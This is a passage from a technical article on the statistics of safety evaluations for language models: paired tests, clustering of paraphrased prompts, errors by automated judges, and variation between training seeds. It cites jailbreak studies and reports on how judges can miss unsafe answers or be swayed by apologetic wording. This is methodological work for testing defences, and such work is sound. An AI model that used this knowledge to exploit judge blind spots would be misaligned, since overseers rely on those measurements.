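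| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 6 | 17 |

The exact calculation matters at counts this low. For four fixes and no breaks, dividing the difference by its standard error gives 2.0, and therefore an incorrect p-value of 0.045.

Two published comparisons show how the number of changes can matter more than the size of the gain. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports that a different prompt raised the number of flawed cases that Claude Fable 5.1 rejected from 15 to 18 out of 20. That is a gain of 15 percentage points, but it came from four changes one way and one the other, and p was 0.38. *FutureBench* (2026), which tests whether models adopt false answers from text they are given, found a shift of only 1.9 points when it changed the prompt for DeepSeek-V3. There the changes split 22 to 5 among 902 items, and p was 0.002.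 (*FutureBench* describes the comparison as exploratory, and it did not correct for the many others it ran.)

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used the test to check whether making a model cheaper to run had made it worse. Their version is one-sided, so five declines with no improvements are statistically significant. On about 20,000 questions, it detected a drop of 0.29 points in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model (p = 0.025). They estimate that in such comparisons, ignoring the pairing would typically make the standard error about 2.2 times too large.

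They also ran an unchanged Llama model twice with the same command. The scores on 1.3% of the questions changed, and hardware or software changes that should make no difference raised this to as much as 2.8%. Changed scores alone are therefore not a sign of damage, but a tendency to change in one direction could be.

Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping questions whose results are unlikely to change, because prompts on which the models agree add nothing to the test. They ran the original model ten times on a set of 12,032 questions and found 5,604 whose results never changed. Without these, the remaining questions would still have captured 86% to 89% of the changes that appeared in two compressed models. This shortcut is riskier for safety tests, because a regression often starts on a prompt that the old model always refused, and a developer who dropped all such prompts would not see it.

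A broken prompt isn't necessarily a regression either. Suppose the model that fails half the time on 2% of prompts (40 of the 2,000) is trained until its failure probability on each of them is 40%. The new model is safer on all 40, and the overall failure rate falls from 1.0% to 0.8%. With one answer per prompt from each model, the developer should still expect about 12 fixes and eight breaks. The breaks are only chance differences between answers, which the developer could discover by sampling each prompt repeatedly.

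### Averaging repeated answers

Pairing and repeated answers reduce different parts of the variance. For a paired comparison with *K* answers from each model, the standard error is

SE = √([Var(x_A − x_B) + (E[σ²_A] + E[σ²_B])/K]/n)

The first term is small when training changes the failure probabilities only a little, which is the case of interest here. In the example with 40 unreliable prompts, the first term is 0.0002 and the sum of the two answer variances is 0.0098, so nearly all the noise comes from the answers. Sampling ten answers per prompt cuts the standard error from 0.22 to 0.08 points and raises the power from about 15% to about 74%.

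Using 20,000 different prompts with one answer each would give slightly more power, about 81%, for the same number of answers. A new prompt helps at least as much as another answer to an existing prompt, because it reduces both parts of the variance. But writing 18,000 more good prompts may be far harder than collecting that many more answers.

Wang calculated the smallest difference between two models' HumanEval scores that would reach p < 0.05. The table shows the results for typical pairs of models that solve about half of the test's 164 programming problems.

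| Analysis | One answer per problem | Many answers, averaged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unpaired | 11 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 8 points | 2–4 points |

Either method alone helps only a little because the other source of noise remains.

Wang's second example compares two training runs that start from the same checkpoint, using the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. A paired analysis with one answer per task gave a z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) of 1.7, just short of the 1.96 needed for significance. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the z-score to 3.5, which gives a p-value of about 0.0005.

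Averaging scores over checkpoints takes little extra work if the developer has already tested them, but the average describes a stretch of training rather than the final checkpoint, which is the one a developer would release. It also doesn't measure what a new run with another seed would produce. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found a smaller benefit from averaging in *Signal and Noise*, a study from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). They checked how often the ranking of two small models matched the ranking of larger models trained on the same data. Averaging the final checkpoints raised the rate of agreement from 68.9% to 71.3% on an average of 30 tasks.

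When a developer samples ten answers to each of 2,000 prompts, it should average the ten scores for each prompt and calculate the standard error from the 2,000 averages, because answers to the same prompt are related. A common mistake is to treat the answers as 20,000 independent results, which makes the standard error too small whenever prompts differ in difficulty.

Averaging many answers to each question, like using a very large test set, can make trivial differences statistically significant. Wang describes two models answering 100 true-or-false questions, where one gets each question right 60% of the time and the other 61%. Enough answers would make that gap significant, yet both models would get every question right if they answered each one many times and gave the majority answer. Wang recommends averaging for most controlled experiments but warns that training, or another change,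 can raise the average by making answers more consistent without improving the model's best answer.

Diversity in a model's answers to the same prompt matters for safety because users can try again. A model that always fails on 1% of prompts has the same average failure rate as one that fails 1% of the time on every prompt. If an attacker sends each prompt 100 times, the first model still fails on 1% of prompts, but the second gives at least one harmful answer on about 63% of them. Among prompts that produced full compliance at least once in 20 answers, Larsen estimated that the median number of attempts before the first success was two. A developer worried about persistent attackers should therefore report the chance of at least one failure in a stated number of attempts, alongside the average.

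### Paraphrases and related prompts

Developers of safety test sets often write several versions of one request, translate it into other languages or wrap it in different jailbreaks. This violates the assumption, used in the formulas so far, that prompts are drawn independently. If the model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others, so 2,000 such prompts contain less information than 2,000 unrelated ones.

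Clustered standard errors correct for this. The developer puts related prompts into groups, or clusters, and assumes independence only between groups. Miller's formula starts from the ordinary variance and adds a term for every pair of prompts in the same group, which is positive when their scores tend to be high or low together. For groups of equal size *m*, the correction multiplies the standard error by roughly

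√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two labels in the same group.

Suppose the 2,000 prompts consist of 200 requests in ten versions each. If ρ is 0.3, the old model's standard error rises from 0.22 to 0.43 percentage points, and the test is about as informative as one with 540 unrelated prompts. If all ten versions of a request always get the same label, the test is only as informative as one with 200 unrelated prompts, and the standard error is 0.70 points.

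Miller found corrections of this size on real tests of Anthropic models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and accounting for clustering tripled the standard error. The standard error nearly doubled on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. It rose by only about 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

Paired comparisons need the same correction, applied to the differences between the models. If *d* is the difference on one prompt and *d̄* is the average difference, the developer adds up *d* − *d̄* within each group, squares the group totals, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by *n*. If the ten fixed prompts in the running example are versions of one request and the six broken ones are versions of another, the standard error of the difference is 0.58 points instead of 0.20. Training has then improved the responses to one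 request and worsened the responses to another, which is almost no evidence about its effect on requests in general.

McNemar's test has no such correction built in. Six fixes and no breaks give p = 0.031, but that value is too small if the six prompts are paraphrases of each other. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) applies the exact test to 635 rules as if they were independent, although the rules come in groups that share a scenario. When the paper allows for this grouping, the uncertainty in a single score is 15 to 25 percentage points either way. The pairing removes part of that uncertainty, but some of the paper's p-values are probably still too small.

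Grouping prompts takes judgement. Paraphrases of the same request clearly belong together. Prompts that use the same jailbreak template may too, since a training change that defeats the template would fix all of them at once. The groups should match how the developer collected the prompts. If the developer chose 200 requests and then wrote ten versions of each, the ten versions of a request form one group. With only a few groups, even the clustered standard error becomes unreliable.

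### Graded scores and log-probabilities

Labeling each answer only as safe or unsafe discards information. Suppose training lowers the failure probability on a prompt from 5% to 4%. If each model answers once, both answers will be safe about nine times out of ten, and the labels will show no change. A graded score can reveal such shifts. The judge might rate the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 10, or the developer might use log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to particular text.

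When the answer is a single word or letter, Miller recommends scoring the model by the probability it gives the correct option, which removes the variance from sampling answers. In the example with evenly spread probabilities, this cuts the total variance by two-thirds, a reduction that repeated sampling can only approach. The method doesn't work if the model has to reason before it answers or if the answer is a long text.

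Heineman and colleagues replaced the usual scores on 30 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming with bits per byte, the negative log-probability of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes. They defined signal as the largest gap between any two models' scores and noise as the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, each divided by the average score. The table shows the ratio of signal to noise, and how often the training data that produced the better of two 150-million-parameter models also produced the better model at one billion parameters.

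| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Correct rankings, usual score | Correct rankings, bits per byte |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |

Rankings improved on 90% of the benchmarks. The biggest gains came on tasks that small models almost never solve, where the usual score is close to zero for every model. Rare safety failures pose a similar problem, so log-probabilities might help there too. But the study did not test safety, and it measured noise from fluctuation during training, not from a limited set of prompts.

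A less noisy score, such as bits per byte, can still be harder to predict. When Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict the score of a 13-billion-parameter model, switching to bits per byte reduced the prediction error on 73% of the benchmarks but raised it sharply on others. On SQuAD, a reading test, the error rose from 7.6% to 27.8%.

A safety score based on log-probabilities can also misrepresent how a model behaves. A developer could measure the probability of one harmful answer, but the model might give the same help in other words. The probability that an answer begins with a refusal can also mislead, because some answers open with an apology and then comply.

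Logarithms also give the most weight to changes that users would never notice. If the probability of a harmful answer falls from one in a million to one in a billion, its log-probability falls by about 10 bits. A fall from 20% to 10% is only one bit, though it prevents far more harm. A training run could therefore improve the average log-probability by making harmful answers even rarer on prompts that were already safe, while its overall failure rate rises.

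Ratings from a judge stay closer to behaviour, but their average can hide what changed. It might fall because mildly bad answers became milder while the worst ones stayed the same. Converting the ratings back to pass or fail avoids this problem, but Kübler and colleagues found that reducing graded scores to two values made their test less able to detect a decline. They recommend using a permutation test on the graded scores instead. This test randomly swaps the two models' scores on each prompt many times and counts how often the swapped data show a difference at least as large as the real one.

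A developer can test whether a graded score is useful by trying it on older models whose failure rates clearly differ. If the score ranks them correctly, the developer can use it to help choose between training recipes early on. The developer still needs the failure rate to decide whether to release a model, because a lower average rating isn't enough to work out how many harmful answers users will get.

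## Errors made by automated judges

The calculations so far have treated every safety label as correct. But an automated judge labels most answers, and its mistakes can make a real difference between two models look smaller or make two equally safe models look different.

### How wrong labels shrink a difference

A judge's sensitivity, *s*, is the share of unsafe answers that it labels unsafe. Its specificity, *c*, is the share of safe answers that it labels safe. If the true failure rate is *p*, the judge flags *s* × *p* of all answers correctly and (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*) by mistake. The observed failure rate is therefore

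observed rate = s × p + (1 − c)(1 − p) = (1 − c) + (s + c − 1) × p

If *s* and *c* are the same for both models, the term 1 − *c* cancels when the developer subtracts one observed rate from the other. This leaves the true difference multiplied by *s* + *c* − 1, which statisticians call Youden's index, or *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

Suppose the judge flags 90% of unsafe answers and passes 99% of safe ones. True unsafe rates of 1.0% and 0.8% would then be measured as 1.89% and 1.71%, and the difference would shrink from 0.20 to 0.18 points. Detecting the difference would take a much larger sample with this judge than with a perfect one.

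| Judge | Observed failure rates | Prompts per model for 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No mistakes | 1.00% and 0.80% | 35,000 |
| Misses 10% of unsafe answers | 0.90% and 0.72% | 39,000 |
| Flags 1% of safe answers | 1.99% and 1.79% | 74,000 |
| Both | 1.89% and 1.71% | 88,000 |

Wrong flags hurt the evaluation more than missed failures do because safe answers are so common. This judge flags about 38 of the old model's 2,000 answers, and about 20 of those are safe. These wrong flags add noise to the count and carry no information about the model's safety. When failures are rare, specificity usually matters more than sensitivity in choosing a judge.

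A constant bias cancels in the difference between two failure rates but not in their ratio. The measured failure rate fell by 9%, from 1.89% to 1.71%, although the true rate fell by a fifth.

Automated judges can miss violations or wrongly flag acceptable answers, and the balance between these errors depends on the judge and its instructions. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how models handle human rights, the Fanar model with one set of instructions missed violations about 20 times as often as it wrongly flagged acceptable answers. Adding a few worked examples reduced the ratio to about five to one. Rewriting the judge's instructions between two model versions therefore changes the measurement, so the developer should rescore the old version's answers with the new instructions.

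### When the judge's errors differ between models

Keeping the same judge and instructions doesn't guarantee the same error rates, because a new model gives the judge different answers to read. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, separates the two effects. Adapted to failure rates, the formula is

observed change = J × true change + Δs × p + Δf × (1 − p)

Here *J* is Youden's index on the old model's answers, *p* is the new model's true failure rate, Δ*s* is the change in sensitivity, and Δ*f* is the change in the share of safe answers that the judge flags. The first term has the right sign but is too small. The other two terms have nothing to do with whether the model became safer, and they can easily outweigh the first when the two versions are similar.

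If training gives the new model a blunter style, the judge might flag 1.2% of its safe answers instead of 1.0%, a difference of four in every 2,000. The new model's observed rate is then 1.91%, against 1.89% for the old one, so the real improvement no longer shows. If the judge instead flags only 0.8% of the new model's safe answers, the observed improvement is 0.38 percentage points, about twice the real one. If the two models are equally safe, the same drop in wrong flags creates an apparent improvement of 0.20 points.

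More prompts make this problem worse. If two models are equally safe but wrong flags drop by that amount, a test on 2,000 prompts per model gives a significant result about 8% of the time. With the 88,000 prompts that the table recommends, it does so about 88% of the time. The test is detecting a real difference in how often the judge wrongly flags each model's answers.

*Style Over Substance* (2026) found that adding one decorative sentence to an answer, without changing its content, changed 8–20% of safety verdicts from particular judges, including a deployed guard model. It recommends restyling the answers, scoring them again and publishing the share of verdicts that change. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested how features such as apologies and citations affect judges that compare two answers. Refusals often contain an apology, so a judge may treat the apology itself as a sign of safety.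 *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found such wording can flip safety preferences by up to 98%. That figure is for choices between two answers, so it doesn't measure how often a judge would mislabel a single answer. But training can change how a model refuses, as OpenAI's safe-completions method does, and a judge that relies on apologies may then score the new answers differently.

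Li measured how often a fixed judge misleads developers who compare successive versions of a model. The study used 20 pairs of coding agents and 250 software-repair tasks with automatic tests that show whether each repair worked. Three judges each compared all 20 pairs, and in 32 of the 60 comparisons Li detected a difference in the judge's bias between the two versions. In eight comparisons, the judge's labels alone showed an improvement that the test results could not confirm. The judges also accepted a larger share of the failed repairs from more capable agents. If the same is true of harmful answers, judges will miss more of them as models improve, and newer models will look safer than they are. Results on coding tasks alone cannot establish this, and the repairs in Li's preprint have not yet had an independent human review.

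### How much depends on the choice of judge

A developer who uses only one judge can't see how different the score would have been with another. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) proposes a framework called total evaluation error, which counts this variation as part of the uncertainty. The developer runs a small pilot in which several judges repeatedly score the same answers under several wordings of the instructions. A statistical model then splits the variance of the scores among prompts, judges, wordings and their combinations, and predicts how precise a larger test would be.

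The safety application used 36 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark published by the non-profit MLCommons, and 141 answers from four leading models. Differences between the three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score. Disagreement about particular answers added 16.7%, and differences in how the judges reacted to the wording of the instructions added 12.4%. The wording alone and random variation between repeated calls each contributed less than 0.5%.

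In the safety application and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the correct intervals were two to three times as wide. Extra data did not help. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, conventional 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons. With 2,000, they contained the target value only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around one judge's assessments.

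These results apply to the score of a single model more directly than to a difference between two. If one judge is stricter than another by the same amount for every model, a comparison that uses the same judge throughout isn't affected. What would affect it is a judge that is strict with one model and lenient with the other, and Messing acknowledges that the framework doesn't yet capture this. Three judges and 36 prompts are also too few to fix the percentages for other tests. (MLCommons paid for the work.)

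Using several judges reduces the dependence on any one of them. Messing estimated that three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra cost by rotating the judges, so that each scores an equal share of the answers. The paper tested this on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, with five models that also served as the judges. A single judge chosen at random disagreed with the full panel about which model was best in 51% of trials, and rotation reduced this to 20%. For a paired comparison, the developer should give both models' answers to a prompt to the same judge, so that the judge's strictness cancels out for each prompt. Rotation can't remove a bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for answers that apologize.

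### Why agreement with humans is not enough

Researchers often check a judge against human labels on a small sample, report good agreement, and then run significance tests on the judge's labels. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, used simulations to show that this can produce far too many false alarms. Agreement is usually measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when the judge and the humans agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Values above 0.8 are conventionally called almost perfect. For safe-or-unsafe labels, the false-alarm rate could be about 37% even with a kappa of 0.81, instead of the 5% set by the significance threshold.

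For ratings on a five-point scale, false alarms were most frequent when agreement was between about 0.8 and 0.9. This happens because a test responds to the size of the bias relative to the noise. A judge with few random errors and a small systematic preference for one group of answers will produce a consistent false difference, which more random errors might have obscured.

In another example from Arawjo, this one with real data, six judges scored 860 student essays on four topics. Their average score agreed with human ratings on a sample with a kappa of 0.66. The judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but trained human raters had scored every essay, and their ratings did not (p = 0.47). The judges had mainly overrated the essays on one topic, and averaging their scores did not correct this because they tended to make the same mistake.

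Agreement figures are even less informative when failures are rare. The judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity agrees with a perfect human rater on 98.9% of the old model's answers, with a kappa of 0.62. A reader can't tell from either number that more than half of the judge's flags are wrong, or whether it would flag the new model's safe answers at the same rate.

### Prediction-powered inference

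Arawjo's solution is to correct every test that uses a judge, however good the agreement looks. Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, estimates the judge's bias from a small set of human labels and includes the uncertainty of that estimate in the result. For the old model's failure rate it could work like this:

1. The judge labels the 2,000 answers and flags 38, or 1.9%.
2. Humans and the judge both label 300 more answers, to prompts drawn at random from the same population. The humans find three unsafe answers. The judge flags those three and three safe ones.
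3. The judge's estimated bias is 6/300 − 3/300, or 1.0 percentage point. Subtracting it from 1.9% leaves a corrected failure rate of 0.9%.
4. The standard error combines the uncertainty in the judge's score, 0.31 points, with the uncertainty in the bias, 0.57 points. The result is √(0.31² + 0.57²), or 0.65 points.

The uncorrected 95% interval runs from 1.3% to 2.5% and excludes the true rate of 1.0%. The corrected interval includes the true rate but is wider, running from 0% to 2.2%.

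In this case the judge has actually made things worse, since the 300 human labels alone would give a standard error of 0.57 points. A refinement called PPI++ deals with this by giving the judge's labels a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how well they predict the human ones. Arawjo expresses the benefit as an effective number of human labels:

n_eff = n/(1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

where *n* is the number of human labels, *N* the total number of answers and ρ the correlation between judge and human labels. For the judge in the example ρ² is about 0.42, so 300 human labels are worth about 475. Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and abandoning the judge if it is below 0.2.

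To compare two models, the developer applies the same steps to the differences between them. Humans label both models' answers to the same randomly chosen prompts, so the correction accounts for any bias that favours one model. The developer must not use those labels to adjust the judge's instructions, because the judge would then look more accurate on the labelled answers than it is on the rest.

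Arawjo's minimum of 30 human labels per model is far too low for rare failures. If 1% of a model's answers are unsafe, a sample of 30 will contain no unsafe answers about three times in four. The judge and the humans will then often agree on all 30, so the correction will treat the judge as perfect. Arawjo recognises this risk and suggests adding two imaginary disagreements to the labelled set, one in each direction.

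Using a judge also reduces the number of human labels needed by only a limited amount. Even if the judge labelled an unlimited number of answers, detecting the improvement from 1.0% to 0.8% with separate prompts for each model would take about 21,000 human labels per model, compared with 35,000 without a judge. Pairing reduces both numbers, but the judge can then help less, because two versions of a model succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks and the judge may not predict the few differences well. In Li's coding study, adding the judge's labels to the automatic test results for 80 tasks narrowed the interval for a paired difference by only 5%.

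### Modelling the judge's error rates

Another approach estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity and solves the earlier formula for the true failure rate:

p = (observed rate + c − 1)/(s + c − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests. It corrects the observed 1.89% to 1.0%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this kind of correction for language-model judges, with an interval that reflects uncertainty in both the test and the estimated error rates.

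When failures are rare, that second uncertainty is large. If the developer estimates the specificity at 98% instead of the true 99%, the corrected failure rate comes out at −0.1%. The difference between two models is less affected, because an error in the specificity cancels if the developer uses the same estimate for both. The correction then divides the difference and its standard error by *J*, which returns the estimated improvement to its proper size but does not increase the test's power.

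A developer might want to estimate the error rates once and reuse them for every later version, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows why this is risky. If the error rates differ between models, reusing them introduces a bias, which the correction enlarges by dividing it by *J*. On one subject of a multiple-choice test, reused error rates led to a confident conclusion that the better of two models was worse. Li's study found the same problem in successive versions of coding agents, where reusing the old version's error rates raised the average error of a comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

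In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, using human-labelled and judge-labelled answers from one model. They restrict each error rate to a range that is plausible given the human labels, which adds some bias but reduces noise. On their tasks, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with simpler methods, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped answers by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

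These ranges are wide when failures are rare. In the example with 300 human labels, the judge caught all three unsafe answers and flagged three of the 297 safe ones. Under Shen and colleagues' rule, the range for the sensitivity would run from 59% to 97%, and the range for the share of safe answers flagged would run from about 0.6% to 2.1%. The second range is more than seven times as wide as the improvement the developer wants to measure. The method can make an estimate of one model's failure rate more stable, but it adds no information about the judge beyond what the 300 labels contain.

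### A benchmark with a judge above its error target

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates for a judge in actual use. The benchmark sends 264 harmful requests to eight models, both directly and rewritten as jailbreaks, and a group of language models judges the answers. This judge passed 16.4% of the answers that humans labelled unsafe and flagged 37.9% of those they labelled safe. Both rates are above the project's target, although the team chose a judge that would miss few unsafe answers and accepted more wrong flags in return.

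With those rates, *J* is 0.46, so the judge would shrink any difference between two models by more than half. But the rates cannot apply to the benchmark as a whole. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe answers and 83.6% of unsafe ones would flag at least 37.9% of any set of answers, but this judge flagged only 18.65% of the answers to jailbreaks. The Rogan–Gladen formula would give an impossible failure rate of −42%. The 859 answers that humans labelled were probably harder to judge than those in the benchmark, where plain refusals may have been more common. They also came from different prompts and a different group of models. Error rates measured on one set of answers can be badly wrong for another.

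The human labels have limits too. Nine reviewers labelled the first 40 answers and agreed well on the final verdict, but a single reviewer labelled the rest.

The benchmark grades each model relative to a reference model, which removes the part of the judge's error that all models share. Maple and colleagues warn that errors may also depend on an answer's length and format, and those would remain. Three of the eight models had lower observed failure rates under attack than on the plain requests. These models may have recognised the attacks, but the judge may also have failed to understand some disguised answers. MLCommons did not publish results for each model by type of harm because of the judge's errors. Any margin of error would have covered only the choice of prompts, not those errors.

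### Where to use human labels

In the running example, a developer can use human reviewers much more efficiently by having them check every answer the judge flags. This removes all the wrong flags, leaving only missed answers as a source of error. The comparison then needs about 39,000 prompts per model, as in the second row of the earlier table, and reviewers read about 700 flagged answers from each model instead of labelling 21,000 randomly chosen answers.

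This design is weak because it assumes the judge misses the same share of unsafe answers from both models. If the judge's sensitivity fell from 90% on the old model to 72% on the new one, two equally safe models would appear to differ by a fifth in their rate of unsafe answers. Reviewers should therefore also read a random sample of the answers that the judge passed, and the analysis must account for flagged and passed answers having different chances of being reviewed. With this judge, only about one passed answer in 1,000 is unsafe, so a sample of several thousand will contain only a few unsafe answers. The sample would show whether the judge had begun to miss most of the new model's unsafe answers, but it probably wouldn't detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 72%.

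## Differences between runs that vary only in their random seed

If a developer ran each recipe only once, even perfect labels on unlimited prompts would not show which recipe is safer. Each run is a single observation of what a recipe produces, so the comparison has a sample size of one on each side. This is the clustering problem on a larger scale, because all 2,000 labels from one model are affected by the same random variation in its training run.

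### More prompts or more runs

Suppose that repeated runs of one recipe, each with its own seed, produce models whose true failure rates vary around 1.0% with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. (The 0.3 is an assumption made for the example.) If the developer makes *R* runs of each recipe and tests every model on its own *n* prompts, the standard error of the difference between the recipes is

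SE = √(2 × [τ² + p(1 − p)/n]/R)

where τ is the standard deviation between runs. More prompts shrink only the second term in the brackets. With one run of each recipe and an unlimited number of prompts, the standard error is √2 × 0.3, or 0.42 points, which is twice the improvement the developer is looking for.

The table shows what happens if the developer leaves out τ and calculates the standard error from the prompts alone. Both recipes are equally safe here, with an average failure rate of 1.0%, and the developer runs each one once.

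| Prompts per model | Standard error from prompts alone | Standard error including runs | Comparisons that come out significant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 0.31 points | 0.53 points | 24% |
| 35,000 | 0.08 points | 0.43 points | 73% |
| 2,000,000 | 0.01 points | 0.42 points | 96% |

Nearly all of the significant results in the bottom row reflect a real difference between the two checkpoints, but they are false positives if taken as evidence that the recipes differ. Evaluating on more prompts makes these false positives more common.

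The number of runs per recipe for 80% power follows from the same reasoning as the number of prompts:

R = 2 × 2.80² × τ²/δ²

With a standard deviation τ of 0.3 points and a true difference of 0.2, this gives about 36 runs per recipe, or 72 in all, even if the developer measures every model perfectly. Four runs per recipe would be enough if τ were 0.1 points, but nearly 100 would be needed if it were 0.5. With one run of each recipe and a τ of 0.3, the minimum detectable effect is 1.19 points, which is more than the old recipe's failure rate.

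The developer also has to estimate the spread, which is impossible with one run and imprecise with only a few. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation extends from about half the measured value to more than six times it, if the failure rates are normally distributed.

### An experiment with 150 models

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the seed affects refusals. Language models usually learn to predict text in pretraining, which takes most of the computing time. Post-training then teaches them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

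The experiment started from 75 pretrained models with one billion parameters each, taken from an Ai2 collection called DataDecide. They cover 25 recipes for pretraining data, with three pretraining seeds for each. Chang and colleagues gave every model the same safety post-training twice, with a different seed each time, which produced 150 models. The post-training seed changed only the order of the training examples.

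Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each, and a judge decided whether each answer was a refusal. This gave every model a non-refusal rate for each prompt. Chang and colleagues calculated how strongly these rates correlate between two models and corrected for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt.

| What the two models have in common | Average correlation |
| --- | --- |
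| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 |

The order was the same for all 25 data recipes. Pretraining again on the same text changed which jailbreaks worked almost as much as pretraining on different text did.

A safety score usually reports how often a model fails rather than which prompts it fails on, and the data mattered more for this overall rate. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in the models' average non-refusal rates (95% interval 12–70%), the pretraining run for 32% (16–59%) and the post-training seed for 19% (11–37%). The intervals overlap so much that the ranking is uncertain, but the data clearly do not explain all of the variance.

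A single model's result estimated its data recipe's average with a standard error of 3.44 percentage points. This was about as large as the spread among the 25 recipes' averages, which had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, they got the opposite order from a comparison of all six models per recipe 23.4% of the time. Three pretraining runs per recipe, with one post-training seed each, would reduce the standard error to 1.99 points. By the formula above, detecting a 3.5-point difference between two recipes would take about 16 separately pretrained models per recipe.

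### Old attacks, paired tests and reused seeds

A test made from an old model's weak points favours the new model even if only the seed has changed. Chang and colleagues took the tenth of the prompts that most often broke one model and tried them on other models. They used half of the first model's answers to choose the prompts and the other half to measure how often it broke, so that chance in the selection would not inflate the rate. A second model from the same pretraining run broke on these prompts almost as often as the first. A model from another run on the same data broke about 7% less often. A developer who retrained from scratch and changed nothing else could therefore expect to see an improvement of about that size.

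The new model may also be most vulnerable to a different attack. Among 91 attack templates (standard wrappers for a harmful request), the most successful one was the same for both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data.

Pairing also helps less when two models come from different pretraining runs, because they have fewer failures in common. Even perfect pairing would remove only the variation due to prompt difficulty, leaving the random variation between runs.

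A developer who gives an old and a new recipe the same seed can't expect the random effects in the two runs to cancel. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more from its original seed, with identical starting weights and the same data order. The weights began to diverge at the first training step because some GPU calculations don't give exactly the same result every time. After post-training, models from these repeated runs had an average correlation of 0.844 with models from the original run and with each other. For the same data, the correlation was 0.814 between models from different seeds and 0.985 between models that shared a pretraining run.

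### What small models can say about large ones

All these models are much smaller and much less safe than the ones that leading companies release. The judge counted 53% of their answers to jailbreaks as non-refusals. Human labels on a sample suggested that the true figure was about 28%, because the judge had misclassified many refusals as compliance. The spread between runs could be quite different for the model in the running example, which fails on 1% of prompts.

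The judge's errors probably do not explain the main finding. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model wrote each one. Using their labels, the correlation was 0.156 higher for models that shared a pretraining run than for models that shared only the data (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294). Using the judge's labels for the same answers, the difference was 0.203.

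Chang and colleagues also repeated the comparison for one data recipe with models of 150 million and 300 million parameters. The gap between the two kinds of pair was 0.204 at 150 million and 0.211 at 300 million, compared with 0.171 at one billion. The effect therefore appears at all three sizes, but these small models are a weak basis for predicting its strength in a model hundreds of times larger. The experiment shows that chance differences between runs can matter about as much as the choice of pretraining data, but it doesn't give a value of τ for a leading model.

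A direct measurement would take a lot of compute. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier project that pretrained ten models of seven billion parameters, using about 15,000 GPU-hours for each, and models of that size are small by current standards.

### Seeds in fine-tuning

Seeds also matter in shorter stages of training, such as fine-tuning, in which a finished model is trained further on a smaller set of data. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two collections of ordinary instructions and answers that contained no safety-related questions. For each combination of model and data, they made five runs that differed only in the seed and tested the resulting models on 440 unsafe requests.

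Fraser and colleagues compared seeds across several models, datasets and lengths of training. The widest gap they found was nine percentage points, for a Llama model that fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. Part of that gap comes from randomness in the answers, because the models answered at temperature 0.7. They also tested at temperature zero, where they attribute the remaining variation to the training seed.

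Large effects were visible despite this variation. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more willing to help with unsafe requests in every combination. The effect of temperature was smaller and less certain. The fine-tuned Llama models gave more harmful answers on average at temperature 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges for the five seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one model might have concluded the opposite.

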